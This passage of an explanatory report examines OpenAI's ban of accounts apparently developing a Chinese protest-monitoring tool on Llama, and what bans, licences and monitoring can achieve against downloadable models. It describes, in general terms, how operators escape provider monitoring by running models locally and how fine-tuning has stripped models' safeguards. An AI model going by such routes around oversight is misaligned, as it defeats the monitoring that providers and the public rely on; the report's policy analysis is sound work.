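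Haver judged that China's military and defence industry had very likely used foreign companies' models to develop intelligence tools, so the use of an American model is no reason to doubt a link with the authorities.

Ohlberg warns against exaggerating what these firms can do. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and was short of money, despite its ties to a national research academy. Her examples mostly concern posting, which platforms try to detect, so they apply less directly to a tool that only reads posts. Still, if a smaller firm was behind the Qianyue assistant, it could well have promised more than it could deliver.

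These sources make the Qianyue pitches plausible but do not confirm them. None of them mentions the Qianyue assistant, and the existence of many such vendors does not show that this one had a working product or the clients it claimed.

### No known vendor

Nobody appears to have publicly identified the tool's vendor, under either the tool's Chinese or English name. OpenAI published no code, web address or company name that researchers could use to trace it. In the "Sponsored Discontent" case, OpenAI could name a company, Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, because some Latin American news sites had printed the name with the operation's articles. A tool that a vendor offers privately to officials leaves no such public record, and "Qianyue" may have been only a working title. The market also has many small local suppliers, so the absence of a well-known product by that name doesn't prove that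 the tool was made up.

It is also unclear whether Beijing ever commented on Peer Review. The New York Times article included no Chinese response. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes what appears to be an official reply, beginning "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned", but it concerns the "cyber special operations" case a year later.

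## What could a ban achieve when the tool ran on a downloadable model?

The ban cut the Peer Review operators off from ChatGPT, but it could not undo the debugging or delete any copy of Llama they had downloaded. If the Qianyue assistant worked before OpenAI closed the accounts, it would have kept working.

### What the operators lost

ChatGPT's help was probably easy to replace. Other chatbots can translate an announcement or fix a program, and the developer already knew of Qwen and DeepSeek. Later in 2025, OpenAI banned the accounts of three groups of malware developers, and Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that ChatGPT had given these groups abilities they could not have got from public sources. Still, losing a familiar tool in the middle of a project can delay a team.

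Banned users also come back. The people behind "Stop News", a Russian influence campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, were using ChatGPT again in 2025, this time mostly for text and video scripts. Scam centres tend to start again after a ban and change whatever they think gave them away.

Refusing a request has similar limits. In October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. The campaign attracted almost no attention, but there is no sign that ChatGPT's advice would have changed that.

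### How much control Meta has

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so every request passes through them. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), this lets a company check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its policies. These measures generally don't work once people have downloaded a model.

| | ChatGPT | Llama 3.1 on the user's own machine |
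|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | OpenAI can examine them | Meta cannot |
| Refusing requests | OpenAI trains the model to refuse and can change its behaviour for everyone | Users can retrain the model to stop refusing |
| Fixing a flaw | OpenAI updates the service | The user decides whether to install a new version |
| Ending access | OpenAI closes the account | Meta can end the licence, but the copy still runs |

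The Qianyue developers probably didn't need to retrain Llama, because summarising public posts about a demonstration is an ordinary request that a model is unlikely to refuse.

Anyone who uses Llama 3.1 accepts Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024), which includes the separate *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*. That policy forbids espionage, which it lists among activities that risk death or bodily harm. It also forbids harassment and the processing of sensitive personal information without any legally required consent. It doesn't mention surveillance, although OpenAI's rule at the time did.

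The Qianyue assistant therefore might not have broken Meta's rules. Reporting on protesters to intelligence agents could well count as espionage. Collecting public posts for an embassy is a less clear case, and the clause on personal information depends on which country's law applies.

Enforcing the licence would be even harder. If someone breaches it, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta first has to learn of the breach, and its policy offers little more than an email address for reporting violations. Meta then has to find the user. The licence also sends disputes to California courts, which have little power over an unidentified developer in China.

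The legal basis for restricting how people use a model is also doubtful. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a law article, argues that companies probably do not own their models' parameters under copyright law and often have no valid contract with the person they would want to sue. It recommends that legislators ban harmful uses directly. Many developers may also never see the restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licences from AI models to the software projects that use them. Where a model's licence restricted its use, only 0.4 per cent of the projects kept those restrictions.

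OpenAI's policies are also terms that a company has written for its users, but OpenAI can close an account without going to court.

In the Peer Review case study, OpenAI wrote that assessing the operation's impact would require input from others, including "operators of any open-source models". A company that hosts Llama for customers could provide such input, since it may have records. But if the Qianyue assistant ran on its developers' own machine, the input would have to come from the developers themselves.

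### What OpenAI could see from ChatGPT

A second purpose of the ban was to let OpenAI publish what it had learned. OpenAI calls its view of what people do elsewhere its "vantage point". Nimmo's example was the other Chinese case, "Sponsored Discontent". According to Axios' *AI+* (2025), he said that without seeing how the operators used AI, "we would not have been able to make the connection" between their tweets and their articles.

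This view matters more for Peer Review because a monitoring tool publishes nothing, whereas tweets and articles are public. The developer's debugging requests may have been one of the few chances for any outside company to notice the tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers of open-weight models use this kind of indirect evidence, because abuse on hosted services can hint at how people misuse downloaded models.

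Others can use the information in different ways. Elsewhere in the February 2025 edition, OpenAI described people using accounts possibly linked to North Korea to debug code that contained unknown addresses for downloading programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect those programs. In another case, OpenAI passed on its findings about a romance scam, and Meta traced the activity to what appeared to be a new scam compound in Cambodia.

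OpenAI reported no comparable result for Peer Review and did not say whether it had given Meta or X anything they could search for. Readers learned that someone had been developing such a tool and which platforms it was supposed to cover. Organisers of Uyghur protests could take that as a warning, although many probably already assumed that Chinese officials read their announcements.

What OpenAI can see also depends on the operators' carelessness. They gave the company their sales pitches, their code and a performance review. A more cautious team could have debugged the code with a model on its own computer, and Axios pointed out that such operations will become harder to detect as locally run models improve. OpenAI's reports may speed this up, since other operators can learn from them how earlier ones were detected. Once OpenAI has closed an account, it also can no longer see what the user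 does next.

So far, however, many operators have remained careless. The law enforcement user was editing internal status reports with ChatGPT months after OpenAI published the Peer Review case. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts belonging to a Russian operation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), these operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them produce material for the campaign itself. People seem to treat a chatbot as office software, and the internal documents they write with it can reveal more than the propaganda they publish.

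### The cost to other users

OpenAI has this view only because it can examine its users' conversations. In the Peer Review case, it read an employee's account of a year at work. Few people will object when the user claims to have written phishing emails, but a company that searches for such users will also come across innocent ones. In its usage policies, OpenAI promises to monitor "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes", but it doesn't explain there what the safeguards and processes are.

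Innocent and malicious requests can also be identical. Nimmo and colleagues call this the "gray zone" and give translating texts, modifying code and creating a website as examples. Much of what the Peer Review operators did falls in this zone. A Uyghur exile might ask ChatGPT to translate the same protest announcement, and a student might ask about the same think tank. The malware analysis code would not stand out if it came from a security researcher. Only the pitches and the code for the tool made the other requests look suspicious.

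OpenAI judges patterns of behaviour instead of single requests. This should reduce mistaken bans, but it intrudes more on privacy because the company has to examine more of a person's history to recognise a pattern. Ordinary users can also share some of these patterns with operators, since many people in China write to ChatGPT during working hours and have to get round OpenAI's restrictions to do so.

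OpenAI sometimes bans accounts by mistake. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported complaints about a wave of bans in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Many of the affected accounts had apparently been shared or used to resell access, but some people said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented, so people could only guess at the reasons. The outlet also described an earlier case in which OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). The company apologised and restored the account eleven days later.

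OpenAI's current policies allow users to appeal. They require approval for intelligence work and forbid using OpenAI's services to interfere with people's human rights or to classify individuals by their social behaviour. The operators of Peer Review would have little chance of keeping their accounts under these rules either.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about governments it approves of. It may grant them exceptions, subject to principles that prohibit "mass domestic surveillance". The Qianyue assistant was meant to watch people outside the client's own country. A ban on "domestic" surveillance alone would not obviously stop an approved agency from getting a similar tool for protests abroad, although the clause on human rights might.

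### Did Meta's openness help China?

American politicians were already arguing about Llama when OpenAI named it in the Peer Review case. On 1 November 2024, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. Six Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built it by further training Meta's Llama 2 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The researchers' article appears to be the one from June 2024 that Haver discusses.

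Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that they could have achieved much with so little data. The same Reuters story mentioned a Chinese paper on using Llama for "intelligence policing", which would have the model process large amounts of data to help police make decisions. That proposed use is closer to the Qianyue assistant than ChatBIT is.

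Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". In a statement quoted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), the company called the alleged role of one outdated model "irrelevant", because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in overtaking the United States and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast. Nover, in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, wrote that Meta had taken unspecified action against the developers. But the Reuters story mentions only measures to prevent misuse, and it is hard to see what action Meta could have taken against people who already had the model.

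Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, took ChatBIT as proof that the United States needed export controls to keep American AI from China. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he did not see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar".

Meta's reply on Peer Review was almost the same. According to *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, a Bloomberg article in The Star, the company said that if the operators had used its model at all, it was probably one of many available to them, including Chinese models. Meta then repeated its sentence about the trillion dollars nearly word for word.

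The critics argue that open releases help Chinese AI companies catch up by letting them study and build on American models. Peer Review is not evidence for this, since its operators were apparently building an application rather than a competing model. The critics also argue that open releases give surveillance contractors a capable tool that nobody can take back. Peer Review supports this second claim, at least as far as the developer's intentions go.

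The evidence mostly supports Meta's reply on whether withholding Llama would have made a difference, since the developer could probably have switched to Qwen or DeepSeek. But "irrelevant" is too strong here. The code named Llama more often than any other model, so the developer must have had some reason to use it, if only that they had started with it.

Defenders of open models also argue that hosted ones are not as safe as they look. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research in which people removed the safeguards of both Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through further training, a service OpenAI offered its customers. This is a fair objection to relying on safeguards, but the people running the Qianyue assistant would hardly have needed to remove any. The advantage of a hosted model here is that the company can notice a steady stream of protest posts and cut the customer off.

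### OpenAI's own interest in open models

OpenAI had its own interests in this dispute. According to the Bloomberg article, it had spent the months before the announcement warning American politicians that Chinese-built AI threatened the country's economy and security. At the same time, it was considering releasing its own open models because of competition from DeepSeek and others. The Peer Review case fit those warnings and embarrassed Meta, a competitor. Meta and DeepSeek could not examine the evidence involving them.

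Some later cases touch OpenAI's business more directly. In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning probable Chinese accounts that blamed data centres, which OpenAI itself depends on, for higher electricity bills. The same report, *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), described a network on X that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT data.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This put OpenAI in the same position as Meta, since banning a contractor's ChatGPT account will not stop the contractor from using a downloaded copy of gpt-oss to summarise posts about protests.

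A Chinese contractor now has less need for either company's models. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the leading closed ones. Such models can both debug code and summarise posts. A team building the Qianyue assistant today could do all the work on its own machines, and OpenAI would learn of it only if someone still used ChatGPT for part of it.
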